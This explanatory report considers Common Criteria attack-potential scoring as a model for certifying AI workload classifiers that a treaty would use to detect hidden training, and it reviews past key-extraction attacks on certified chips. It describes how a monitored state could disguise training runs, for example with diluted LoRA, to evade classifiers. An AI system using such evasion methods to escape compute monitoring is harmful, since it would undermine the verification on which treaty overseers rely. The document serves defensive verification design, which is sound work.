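# Attack-potential ratings from Common Criteria as a model for certifying AI workload classifiers under a treaty

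## What Common Criteria certifies and what a workload classifier does

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the international standard for specifying and evaluating the security of IT products such as chip cards, operating systems and network devices. Government agencies from twelve countries, including the United States, Germany, France and Japan, contributed to the current edition. Its companion manual for evaluators is the Common Methodology for IT Security Evaluation (CEM, ISO/IEC 18045). Laboratories that follow the two documents try to break a product and score the effort that each attack needs. This score, called the attack potential, corresponds to a level of attacker (Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High), and a certificate can state which levels the product has withstood.

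Researchers in AI governance have proposed agreements between states that would restrict the training of large AI models but not other uses of the same chips. Inspectors would then need a way to tell what a data centre is doing. They could use a workload classifier, a program that infers from measurements of chips or data centres whether they are training a model, running one, or doing other work. The inspected party would own the chips and could alter its training runs to mislead the classifier. Other parties would therefore want to know how capable a cheater the classifier can withstand, and Common Criteria already has terms for stating this.

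### Who orders a certificate and who issues it

Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) starts from an owner who has something to protect, called the asset. Many owners lack the knowledge to judge whether a product's protections are sufficient and do not want to rely on the developer's word, so they can order an evaluation. The sponsor requests and supports the evaluation. The developer prepares the product and supplies the evidence the evaluators need.

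An evaluation covers a target of evaluation, a precisely bounded piece of hardware, firmware or software in stated configurations. The target may be a whole product or one component, and the standard forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole. An operating system that customers can configure in hundreds of ways may be certified in only a few of those configurations.

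Two documents define what the laboratory has to test. The security target covers one product and lists the assets, the threats to them, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the security functions that should counter the threats. The protection profile does the same for a type of product, without reference to any one design, and a group of buyers can write one to state their shared needs. Under a treaty, the parties could in principle write a protection profile for workload classifiers, and each supplier would then write a security target for its own classifier.

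The security target for a chip card that holds a secret key would list the key as the asset and its extraction by a thief as a threat. The laboratory tests the protections in the card itself. Other protections lie outside the card, such as the secure premises where the issuer generates the key and loads it. Common Criteria assigns these to the "operational environment", which the evaluators assume is correct and do not check. The certificate holds only if that assumption is true.

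*Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) describes how the evaluation laboratory and the certification body divide the work of certifying hardware products. The laboratory reviews the design and its implementation, runs the tests and reports the outcome to the certification body, which issues the certificate once the evaluation has succeeded. If the laboratory finds a blocking problem, the developer may have to revise the product and submit it again. Under Common Criteria, the certification body also sets standards for the laboratories and monitors the quality of their work, and the laboratory must send it a technical report with the verdict and the reasons for it.

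### The assurance level and the attacker

The best-known number on a certificate is the evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7. Each level is a package of requirements for how thoroughly the developer must document, build and test the product and how deeply the laboratory must examine it. Only one requirement in the package, the vulnerability analysis, refers to an attacker, and its grade is the AVA_VAN level, from 1 to 5. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) pairs the two scales as follows.

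| EAL | AVA_VAN level in the package | Attacker that the product must resist, in the package description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no level given; the evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses |
| 2 | 2 | Basic |
| 3 | 2 | Basic |
| 4 | 3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 5 | 4 | Moderate |
| 6 | 5 | High |
| 7 | 5 | High |

A product certified at EAL3 has withstood attackers of the same strength as one certified at EAL2. EAL3 differs in requiring fuller test coverage and tighter control of the development site. Similarly, EAL7 adds formal methods and more comprehensive testing to EAL6 but does not assume a stronger attacker.

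A product can also be certified against stronger attackers than its EAL implies, because a sponsor may "augment" a package by swapping one component for a stronger one from the same family. A product with EAL4 and AVA_VAN.5, for example, can claim resistance to a High attacker while supplying only the documentation EAL4 requires. A sponsor may not remove a component and still claim the EAL. The AVA_VAN level shows which attacker a product resisted, while "EAL4" alone guarantees resistance only to an Enhanced-Basic attacker.

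The EAL would still matter to a treaty body because of cost. Part 5 describes EAL4 as the highest level that a developer could probably afford to retrofit to an existing product line, which is relevant to any equipment designed before an agreement exists. It describes EAL7 as practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis. A classifier fitted to thousands of power traces is therefore an unlikely candidate for EAL7.

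### Why an agreement would need a workload classifier

Training produces a model's numerical weights, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The same chips do both, and data centres run inference all day for commercial customers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses a proposed international agreement as its policy setting. The agreement would monitor training above certain compute thresholds, restrict or prohibit it, and allow inference. To apply such a rule, inspectors would have to tell the two apart on the monitored hardware.

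*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an earlier version of the problem and compares it with nuclear safeguards. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, and international inspectors verify which. Shavit's own scheme for AI chips relies on firmware instead of a classifier. The firmware would freeze each chip at random moments and save a cryptographic fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would later sample the chips, read the fingerprints, and require the owner to show which training run produced those weights and that the run followed the rules.

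AI chips also do climate modelling and other scientific computing that an agreement would exempt, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to determine whether a given chip was training a neural network. He concluded that some fraction of chips must stay outside the scheme's logging until someone finds a reliable method. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor. A dependable classifier would reduce the share of chips left out.

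*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a classifier could measure when a cloud company checks its customers on behalf of a regulator, so the company owns the hardware and has no wish to cheat. The paper divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement (further refinement on a smaller data set) and deployment, and proposes sorting large workloads into these stages using information that cloud companies mostly collect already. The coarsest information is billing data, which shows how many chips the customer rented, of what type, and for how long. Power consumption and network traffic between machines give more detail. The most detailed measurements come from the chips, such as how busy the cores are and how heavily they use memory.

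By their account, a frontier training run in 2024 should have stood out because it used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among the chips and little internet traffic. The company can look for these signs without reading a customer's code or data, which is much of the method's appeal. Confidentiality would matter at least as much between rival states.

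Later work has focused more on individual chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses physical readings that Nvidia chips always make available, without slowing the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses the verifier's own probe instead of the chip's reporting. The probe records the current on a GPU's auxiliary power supply, and the operator keeps full control of the GPU.

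### Accuracy on honest workloads

Heim and colleagues cite early results in which classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 workloads on an MIT computing cluster. They note that this figure may not carry over to commercial data centres, because researchers had mostly generated the data by running the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and fewer hardware configurations. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error can lead to a report to a regulator. At that rate, a classifier would mislabel about 500 of every 10,000 permitted jobs.

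These cautions concern honest customers. A cheater raises a different problem, because accuracy is an average over the workloads in the test and a cheater does not draw workloads at random from that set. He looks for a disguise that works, meaning any change to the training run that makes the classifier label it as permitted work, and then uses it every time. The figure that matters to a treaty is a minimum:

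detection rate against a cheater with budget B = the lowest detection rate over all disguises that cost no more than B

A classifier could flag 99% of ordinary training runs and still score near zero on this second measure if one affordable disguise defeats it. The value can only fall or stay level as B rises, because a richer cheater has every option a poorer one has, and more. No laboratory can measure the value directly. Testers can try the disguises they think of and record the lowest detection rate, but this gives only an upper bound, since a disguise nobody tried may work better.

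*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes a way to disguise training called diluted LoRA, which updates only a small add-on to the model's weights and scatters the updates among ordinary inference. Most of what the sensor records is then genuine inference, but training is slower. According to the paper, telemetry detects training reliably when the operator is not adversarial, but detection becomes more complicated when the operator manipulates the physical signature. Heim and colleagues anticipated such manipulation in 2024 and compared it to criminals splitting a large bank transfer into several small ones to stay below the reporting threshold.

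An honest state could also set off alarms just by adopting a new type of permitted model, because a classifier gives no guarantee on a declared workload that was absent from the data used to fit it (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026).

### The question, and where the two cases differ

To certify truthfully that a classifier "resists attackers up to level X", a certification body would have to identify on the certificate the version of the classifier, the chips and the sensors, which together make up the target of evaluation. The certificate would also have to define success for the attacker, perhaps as completing a training run above the treaty's limit without raising an alarm. The laboratory would have to show that it had searched for ways to disguise a workload and that every one that worked required more than level X.

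Common Criteria defines attack potential as a measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability. Evaluators use rating tables to turn expertise, time and equipment into points. A product can pass with "residual vulnerabilities", which are weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the expected one could exploit. A classifier certified against Moderate attackers might therefore have a known disguise that defeats it, provided that the disguise scored above Moderate.

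Common Criteria addresses the unauthorised disclosure, modification or loss of use of assets. Users may apply it in other areas of IT, but the standard makes no claim that it is applicable there, and it warns that unsuitable methods or inappropriate products "can result in meaningless evaluation results". It also excludes the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms, so someone else has to assess the mathematics of the cipher a certified card runs. The rule a workload classifier uses to turn measurements into a label would similarly need separate assessment, but there may be no outside body of mathematicians to do it.

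A chip card protects a secret for an owner who wants it kept, such as a bank. The attacker may hold the card, so Common Criteria laboratories are used to opponents with physical possession. With a classifier, the opponent is the host state, meaning the treaty party whose data centres are monitored, and it also controls the power supply, the cooling, the network and the software on the chips. These are the operational environment, which a Common Criteria evaluation takes on trust. A security target for a classifier would have to either include much of the data centre in the target of evaluation or assume good conduct from the party under suspicion.

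A successful attack is also harder to define for a classifier than for a smart card. A laboratory that extracts a key from a card can show the key as proof. A classifier makes statistical judgements and gets some cases wrong even without an attacker. Two laboratories could both find that a disguise evades the classifier in 30% of trials and still disagree on whether the attack succeeded, unless the protection profile had set a threshold beforehand.

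A Common Criteria evaluation above EAL1 depends on the developer's cooperation, and the laboratory works from design documents that the developer supplies. Under a treaty, the developer may be a company in one of the rival states. For this case, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that inspectors would have to verify both that the chips match their claimed design and that the design contains no backdoors. A dishonest designer might also state false performance figures, so inspectors would have to compare the chips with known ones or scan them layer by layer. Shavit raised a related worry that the chipmaker who writes the firmware could collude with the party the firmware monitors.

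### Proposals that come close

A search found no published proposal to rate a workload classifier by Common Criteria attack potential, although a wider search might. Several papers draw on security certification for the hardware around the classifier, and most of them use FIPS 140.

FIPS 140 is the United States government's standard for cryptographic modules, with levels from 1 to 4. According to *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021), independent laboratories analyse each module, and each level requires more protective features. Level 2, for instance, adds a seal or coating that shows damage after tampering. The levels thus mainly describe a module's protective features, whereas an AVA_VAN level describes how capable an attacker the product has resisted.

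The nearest proposal comes from *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop in August 2024. In a single sentence, the paper suggests routine audits against "FIPS-inspired standards tailored to AI hardware" to give governments and operators more confidence. It adds that all its ideas on tampering need extensive research. The suggestion concerns protection against physical interference, not whether a classifier's label is right. The paper also identifies a problem for any certification scheme, because most chip security exists to protect users, and here the users themselves could be the attackers. It defines a "tamper-resistant" measure as one that raises the cost beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all relevant ones, and an attack-potential score expresses much the same idea in points.

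The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes a "FIPS 140-style active mesh" that would detect intrusion into the chip's enclosure and disable the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a fuller design and argues that, for verification, an enclosure only has to make tampering evident, so that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. A disguised workload leaves the enclosure intact, so no seal would reveal it. Even so, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) observes that checks on workloads often presuppose uncompromised hardware, and that there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice.

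*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines a different sort of classifier, approved by an international body, that would run on a model's inputs and outputs. Secure hardware would sign a statement that the classifier had run, and the AI chips would compute only after receiving that signature. The classifier would filter content rather than infer from power or memory use whether the chip is training.

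*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts adversaries into three tiers. For one tier, it lists restructuring workloads to evade classifiers as a realistic attack, alongside changing firmware where the chip's start-up checks are weak. This places classifier evasion on the same scale as hardware attacks, as a Common Criteria rating would also have to do. However, the tiers describe attackers in general, so a laboratory would still need a method for assigning a particular way of disguising a workload to a tier.

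## How an attack-potential rating is calculated

An annex to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), or CEM, sets out the general method for scoring an attack. Chip cards have their own version, which the European Union has written into its certification rules. In both, the laboratory scores specific attacks on the product being evaluated, and the lowest-scoring attack that works determines the product's rating.

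### Finding attacks to score

Before scoring anything, the evaluators search for possible weaknesses, and the AVA_VAN level determines how thoroughly they search. At AVA_VAN.1 they search public sources. At AVA_VAN.2 they also use a list of generic weaknesses and their experience of similar products. At AVA_VAN.3 they concentrate on the parts of the design that worried them during the rest of the evaluation, and from this level upwards their public search must also include conference papers and university theses. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 they fix a method in advance and apply it to all the developer's design evidence.

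The generic list has five headings: bypassing the product's protection, tampering with it, attacking it directly (for example by guessing a password), monitoring the product for leaks, and misuse, which includes wrong configuration. If protection depends on a value the user chooses, such as a password, evaluators must assume the worst case.

For each possible attack, the evaluators describe a scenario, analyze on paper what it would take, and run a penetration test if they need to confirm or disprove the analysis. They may stop before completing the attack once it is clear that the method reaches the asset and that an attacker could realistically do the rest. If an experiment reveals only a few bytes of a secret key, for example, they consider how an attacker would obtain the remaining bytes, perhaps by taking more measurements or trying every possibility.

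### The five factors

The CEM treats attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but it assigns points to five factors, and motivation is not one of them. Motivation matters earlier, when the writer of a security target or protection profile decides which attackers the product should resist, because a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary skills and tools.

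| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a fortnight 2; up to a month 4; up to two, three, four, five or six months 7, 10, 13, 15 or 17 respectively; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target of evaluation | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not exploitable |
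| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out.

Expertise means general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks. Adding people with the same skill does not raise the score. The "multiple experts" level applies only when separate steps call for experts in quite different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

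Knowledge of the target means information specific to this product. The developer shares restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals. If an attack needs several kinds of information, the evaluators score the most closely guarded kind.

Window of opportunity measures how much access to the product an attack needs. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies, "moderate" less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and "difficult" at least a month or at least a hundred copies. "None" means that the attacker cannot get enough access, for example because the attack takes two weeks and the owner changes the key every week, or because guards on regular patrol would find the intruder before the attack is finished. Evaluators cannot rely on patrols if attackers can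 reach the product over a network or if nobody knows where customers will install it.

Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can easily obtain, such as downloaded tools and simple scripts. Specialised equipment takes more effort to acquire. The CEM's examples are power-analysis tools and hundreds of PCs linked across the internet. Bespoke equipment is specially made, very expensive or subject to controls on who may buy it.

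Very different attacks can receive the same score because one factor can often substitute for another. An attacker with better skills or tools, for example, may need less time. A layman who works for more than six months with public information and standard equipment scores 19. A team of experts from different fields (8 points) that uses restricted information (3) and bespoke equipment (7), has easy access (1), and finishes within a day (0) also scores 19. Time alone contributes at most 19 points, one short of the next range in the CEM's scale.

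Evaluators may choose a value between two levels when an attack falls near a boundary. For example, they can give between 1 and 4 points for window of opportunity if an attack needs twenty copies of the product. The CEM describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjusting them to the type of technology. Anyone writing a points table for workload classifiers could rely on this permission, as the smartcard industry has done.

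Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) collects the corrections issued up to 15 October 2025. Its entries for this annex correct cross-references and do not change the points or ranges.

### From a score to a verdict

After scoring and testing the attacks, the evaluators compare the score of each successful attack with the following ranges.

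| Points | Attacker needed to carry out the attack | AVA_VAN levels the product still meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

A product fails the vulnerability assessment if a single attack within the claimed level succeeds. In the CEM's example, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 for a product that the evaluators then break with an attack rated at 21 points. The product fails because AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to attackers with High attack potential, who could carry out this attack. The same result would have been consistent with a claim of AVA_VAN.4.

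If the attack had scored 25 points, the product would have passed, because even AVA_VAN.5 allows weaknesses that only an attacker with "beyond High" attack potential could exploit. The evaluators would have recorded the weakness as a residual vulnerability.

Evaluators can depart from simple addition in a few cases. Weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together, because one can help an attacker reach another, and the product then deserves a lower rating. An attack that depends on an unlikely coincidence may justify a rating other than the one in the table.

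A measure in the operational environment can also rule out an attack completely. Common Criteria gives the example of restricting physical access to authorised users, which may make a tampering weakness impossible to exploit. In a monitored data centre, the authorised users would be the host state's staff, so a treaty laboratory could not rule out tampering on these grounds.

Whoever writes a protection profile uses the tables in reverse. They list the attacks a product must withstand, score each one, and take the highest score as the minimum resistance to require. If the hardest attack on the list requires Moderate attack potential, they can choose AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Parties to an agreement would have to do the same for disguised training runs before any laboratory began its tests.

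### The smartcard version

*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, replaces the CEM's tables for these devices. It belongs to the EU's Common Criteria certification scheme and is based on a text by a group of European certification authorities, with input from the smartcard industry.

ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) lists version 2, in its final text of 16 December 2025, as the applicable version and version 1.2 as archived. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 binding for certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025, while those already under way may continue with the earlier version. The points below come from the February 2025 text of version 2, which the European Cybersecurity Certification Group endorsed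 the following month. Its document history lists only a clarification of the rules on closely guarded information and a reference to a new document on composite products.

Some organisations use the method for more than cards. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) describes an industry group that rates attacks with the same European method. The group's listed subjects also include a way of rating that accounts for the particular features of software attacks.

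### Identification and exploitation

The main change from the CEM is that evaluators score each attack twice, once for identification and once for exploitation, and add the two scores. Identification covers the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works on the product, including the time spent building any test equipment. It ends with a script, a set of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation covers the effort of repeating the attack on another copy of the product using the script. The evaluators assume that a different person does this, and they often estimate the effort without performing the full attack.

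A bank that issues cards wants to know how much effort an attack takes to develop and how much it takes to repeat. An attack that took a laboratory months to develop may take a criminal an afternoon once somebody has published the script. The method assumes the worst case, in which the first attacker shares everything, although ENISA notes that rival criminal organisations might not.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
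|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| | less than one week | 2 | 4 |
| | less than one month | 3 | 6 |
| | more than one month | 5 | 8 |
| | more than four months (by extrapolation only) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | layman | 0 | 0 |
| | proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | expert | 5 | 4 |
| | multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public information | 0 | 0 |
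| | restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | the most closely guarded information ("critical+") | 9 | not practical |
| Access | fewer than 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | fewer than 30 samples | 1 | 2 |
| | fewer than 100 samples | 2 | 4 |
| | more than 100 samples | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | none | 0 | 0 |
| | standard | 1 | 2 |
| | specialised | 3 | 4 |
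| | bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | public or not required | 0 | does not apply |
| | restricted | 2 | does not apply |
| | sensitive | 5 | does not apply |
| | critical | 9 | does not apply |

Time weighs more heavily in exploitation than in identification. An attack that takes most of a day to repeat earns 3 points for time, while a day spent developing it earns 1. Expertise and knowledge weigh slightly less in exploitation, because the script already contains much of what the first attacker had to work out. If the first attack exposes a master key common to all copies, the exploitation phase earns no points, since the key is written into the script.

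The ranges differ from the CEM's, and so do the meanings of the labels. A CEM label describes the attacker who could carry out the attack, whereas a label in the smartcard document describes the strongest attacker the product still resists. The same label therefore represents different results in the two documents. The table below matches the scores by what they mean for the product.

| Strongest attacker resisted | CEM points | Smartcard points |
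|---|---|---|
| none | 0–9 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more |

### Samples, prices and "not practical"

The smartcard version replaces the window of opportunity with the number of samples (copies of the product) an attack uses up. Attackers can buy or steal cards and examine them at home for as long as they like, so the risk of discovery hardly matters. They may still need many cards if the attack works on only some of them, destroys several before it succeeds, or combines information from several cards.

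Evaluators call an attack "not practical" if it needs more than a certain number of samples. The limit depends on *n*, the number of copies that the manufacturer expects to produce. For identification it is the lower of 2,000 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²). For exploitation it is the lower of 500 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³). For 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation.

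Evaluators can also enter "not practical" for time or knowledge, which gives the product a High rating against that attack regardless of the other factors. Whether an attack takes too long to be practical depends on how the card is used. If the issuer deactivates a lost card within days and the card holds only its own keys, a week-long attack is not practical. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack may be worth a year's work. Where evaluators need a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, which is about how long issuers take to replace a generation of cards.

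Equipment ratings depend mainly on the purchase price of each item, not the cost of the whole attack. Equipment counts as standard up to 10,000 euros, specialised between 10,000 and 200,000 euros, and bespoke above 200,000 euros. A high-end oscilloscope is specialised, and a high-end focused ion beam machine, which can cut and add wires inside a chip, is bespoke. The equipment list includes a high-end GPU card as standard but does not cover thousands of such cards in one place.

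Evaluators consider more than price when classifying equipment. They may lower the classification if attackers can rent the machine, and they should check it against the expertise rating, because few people can operate the most advanced tools. If separate steps need clearly different specialised test benches, the equipment counts as bespoke. Similar benches add only one point.

The same attack can lose points over the years as equipment becomes cheaper and attackers gain access to better tools. The effort of inventing a new type of attack also stops counting towards the score after a date that the certification body sets and the European scheme harmonises, even for a product that nobody has attacked before.

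### Open samples

Evaluators often work with special copies of the product that ordinary attackers cannot buy. An open sample lets them run their own test programs or switch off some protections. A sample with known secrets lets them choose or read a secret such as a key, so they can immediately check whether an attack has recovered it.

These samples save a great deal of time. A laser attack, for example, may need the right position on the chip, the right moment and the right energy, and a protected card may disable itself after a few wrong attempts. Evaluators can search for the weak spot on an open sample without losing a card each time, then carry out the final attack on the real product. The laboratory has to explain to the certification body and the developer why it needs the samples, and ENISA tells developers to decline requests that are not tied to a particular attack.

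The score would be too low if it ignored the help that the samples gave, so evaluators rate the attack in two ways. They first estimate every factor for an attacker without the special samples. They then score their own attack and add points for how closely the developer guards the samples, from 0 for samples that anyone can obtain to 9 for samples that never leave the developer. The final score is the lower of the two results. ENISA expects them to be close, and a large gap calls for further analysis.

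The one exception to the rule is that evaluators discard the result obtained with special samples if the attack is not practical without the samples, the samples are not public, and the developer formally states that customers cannot reach the relevant function on devices in the field. The product is then rated as resisting the attack. If the developer later changes that statement, the laboratory must reassess the product.

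Attacks that use machine learning usually depend on such samples. The attacker trains a model on measurements from a chip whose secret he knows, then applies it to measurements from his target. He might not need the developer's samples if a similar product with weaker protection is on sale. ENISA calls this a "sibling product" and requires an analysis of whether one exists. If a sibling product is on public sale but nobody has published that it can serve as a substitute, the evaluators score it as restricted, which adds 2 points for the effort of discovering this.

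### Effort, extrapolation and disputes

ENISA estimates that testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 takes about three person-months after the evaluators finish analyzing possible weaknesses. If the product uses a chip that is already certified, the estimate is one to three person-months. These figures are meant to make evaluations more alike, but a laboratory may depart from them if it gives the certification body its reasons.

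The laboratory must consider at least the types of attack in ENISA's catalogue, which include physical tampering with the chip, faults caused by lasers or voltage changes, analysis of power consumption and software attacks. It does not have to carry out all of them, and it selects the appropriate ones in agreement with the certification body. ENISA also encourages it to look for new types of attack.

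An attacker may be willing to spend longer than three months, so evaluators rate the time the attack would take, even if it exceeds the time they spent on it. The table has an extra row for attacks that would take more than four months. Evaluators may use it only if they understand the attack well enough to calculate how the effort grows, and intuition or a lucky success is not enough. For instance, they could measure how strongly a chip leaks information with some protections switched off, then calculate how many recordings an attacker would need with the protections on.

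The elapsed-time row has no upper limit short of "not practical", so an attack that needs five months receives the same points for time as one that needs two years.

A developer may dispute an extrapolation even when its reasoning is sound. The laboratory must then run additional tests and inform the certification body. The time for these tests is added to the planned effort, so that a dispute about one attack does not reduce the testing of others.

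The laboratory justifies each point value in its technical report, and the developer can challenge the calculation before certification. The developer, the laboratory and the certification body discuss the result, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree. ENISA's public catalogue describes the attacks only in general terms, so the certification bodies also hold more detailed descriptions and example ratings that laboratories can use as a reference.

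### A worked example: extracting an AES key

As a hypothetical example of how the rules work together, a developer has claimed AVA_VAN.5 for a payment card that holds a secret key for AES, a widely used cipher. The evaluators first build a statistical model using cards with known keys, which the developer provides only under a non-disclosure agreement. They then record the target card's power consumption while it encrypts data and use the model to infer its key from small variations in the recordings.

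One expert develops the attack in six weeks, with restricted design documents, fewer than ten cards and a high-end oscilloscope. A proficient person with the script and similar equipment can then extract the key from another card in less than a day.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | more than one month: 5 | less than one day: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
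| Knowledge of the product | restricted: 2 | public: 0 |
| Access | fewer than 10 samples: 0 | fewer than 10 samples: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Samples with known secrets | restricted: 2 | does not apply |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

Exploitation scores zero for knowledge because the script already contains whatever the second attacker needs from the design documents. The total is 17 + 9 = 26.

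The evaluators also have to rate the attack without the special cards, when the attacker cannot build the model and would have to use a cruder method that needs many more recordings. They calculate from the measured leakage that the attacker would take more than four months to develop this attack and up to a month to repeat it on each further card. Identification then earns 16 points (6 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 3) and exploitation 12 (6 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4), for a total of 28. The lower score counts, so the result remains 26.

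A score of 26 lies between 25 and 30, so the card resists Moderate attackers but not High ones. The card therefore fails its AVA_VAN.5 claim, though a claim of AVA_VAN.4 would have been consistent with this attack.

The developer might try to raise the score by guarding the special cards more closely. If they never left its premises, they would earn 9 points instead of 2, and the first calculation would give 33. But the second calculation, which does not involve these cards, would still give 28, so the card would fail. The developer would have to reduce the leakage itself. If that made the attack impractical without the special cards, the exception for special samples could apply and the card would count as resisting the attack. The verdict could then depend on an estimate of an attack that nobody had carried out.

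The CEM's general table gives the same result. Six weeks scores 7 points, an expert 6, restricted knowledge 3, easy access 1 and specialised equipment 4, for a total of 21. An attack with this score requires an attacker with High attack potential, so the card resists attackers only up to Moderate.

Both scores are sensitive to the time the expert needed. If he had developed the attack in three weeks instead of six, the smartcard score would have dropped to 24 and the CEM score to 18. Under either table, the card would have resisted only Enhanced-Basic attackers, and a claim of AVA_VAN.4 would have failed as well.

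## What later attacks showed about certified products

In the payment card example, the evaluators found the attack before the developer received a certificate, but evaluators of several real products missed attacks that outside researchers published years later. Four of these attacks recovered secret keys from certified chips. Some of the chips are used in smartcards and security keys, and others are TPMs (Trusted Platform Modules), which manage secure start-up in most computers.

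### Four attacks on certified chips

| Attack | Certified product | AVA_VAN level | Earliest affected product or certificate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Infineon chips for smartcards and TPMs | 5 (a chip certified in 2014) | 2012 | 2017 |
| TPM-Fail | STMicroelectronics TPM | 4 (the chip's 2016 certificate) | 2018 | 2019 |
| Minerva | Athena IDProtect smartcard | 5 (a sister card) | 2009 | 2019 |
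| EUCLEAK | Infineon chips, including the one in the YubiKey 5 security key | 4 for TPMs, 5 for the others | 2010 | 2024 |

ROCA was a flaw in a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon that caused the library to generate weak RSA keys. According to the security company Qualys, the affected devices date back to 2012, and researchers reported the flaw to Infineon on 1 February 2017. *Comparing certificates*, a page from the public certificate database sec-certs, shows that one affected chip had an EAL5+ certificate with AVA_VAN.5.

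The researchers came from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, the company Enigma Bridge and Ca' Foscari University of Venice. Their attack starts from the public key, so an attacker needs computing power but not the card. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says the attack takes, on average, less than 45 days on one processor for a 1,024-bit key and about 50 years for a 2,048-bit key. With 600 processors, the attack on the longer key would take about a month.

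It was harder to find out which products contained the library. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of Estonia, whose identity cards used an affected chip. The government learned of the problem only in early September 2017, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards. An affected Austrian health provider had sent a memo to all EU members in June, but it named two products with a different certified chip. More than one hundred certificates were linked to those products, but the Estonian card was not among them. An expert could have found the connection by searching the certification documents for the library's version number.

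*TPM-FAIL* (2019) reports that researchers recovered signature keys from an STMicroelectronics TPM using timing data, with and without administrator rights on the computer, and that a remote attack was possible. The paper names a 2018 French certificate for the chip. According to sec-certs, a 2016 certificate for a version with older firmware gives EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.4.

The public vulnerability record *CVE-2019-16863* (CIRCL, 2019) lists devices from before 12 September 2019 as affected, which suggests that a fix existed about two months before publication. For chips without the new firmware, STMicroelectronics advises measures such as replacing a key after a fixed number of signatures (*ST33TPHF2ESPI, ST33TPHF20SPI, ST33TPHF2EI2C and ST33TPHF20I2C TPM 2.0 security recommendations*).

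Minerva affected the Athena IDProtect card, for which the French certification body ANSSI (2012) published a certification report. A later certificate for a sister card lists AVA_VAN.5 (sec-certs, *Athena IDProtect Duo v5 avec application IASECC en configuration ICAO EAC*). According to the news digest Cyware, Minerva took about 30 minutes with an ordinary card reader and a Linux computer, including the time to collect 11,000 signatures.

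The researchers, from the same Masaryk University centre that helped discover ROCA, traced the flaw to a software toolbox that had its own French certificate from 2009 (their project page is CRoCS's *Minerva*). The toolbox's security target described two sets of functions, one protected and the other faster but unprotected. Janovsky and colleagues think the card probably used the fast set by mistake. They found 32 other certificates that refer to vulnerable versions of the toolbox.

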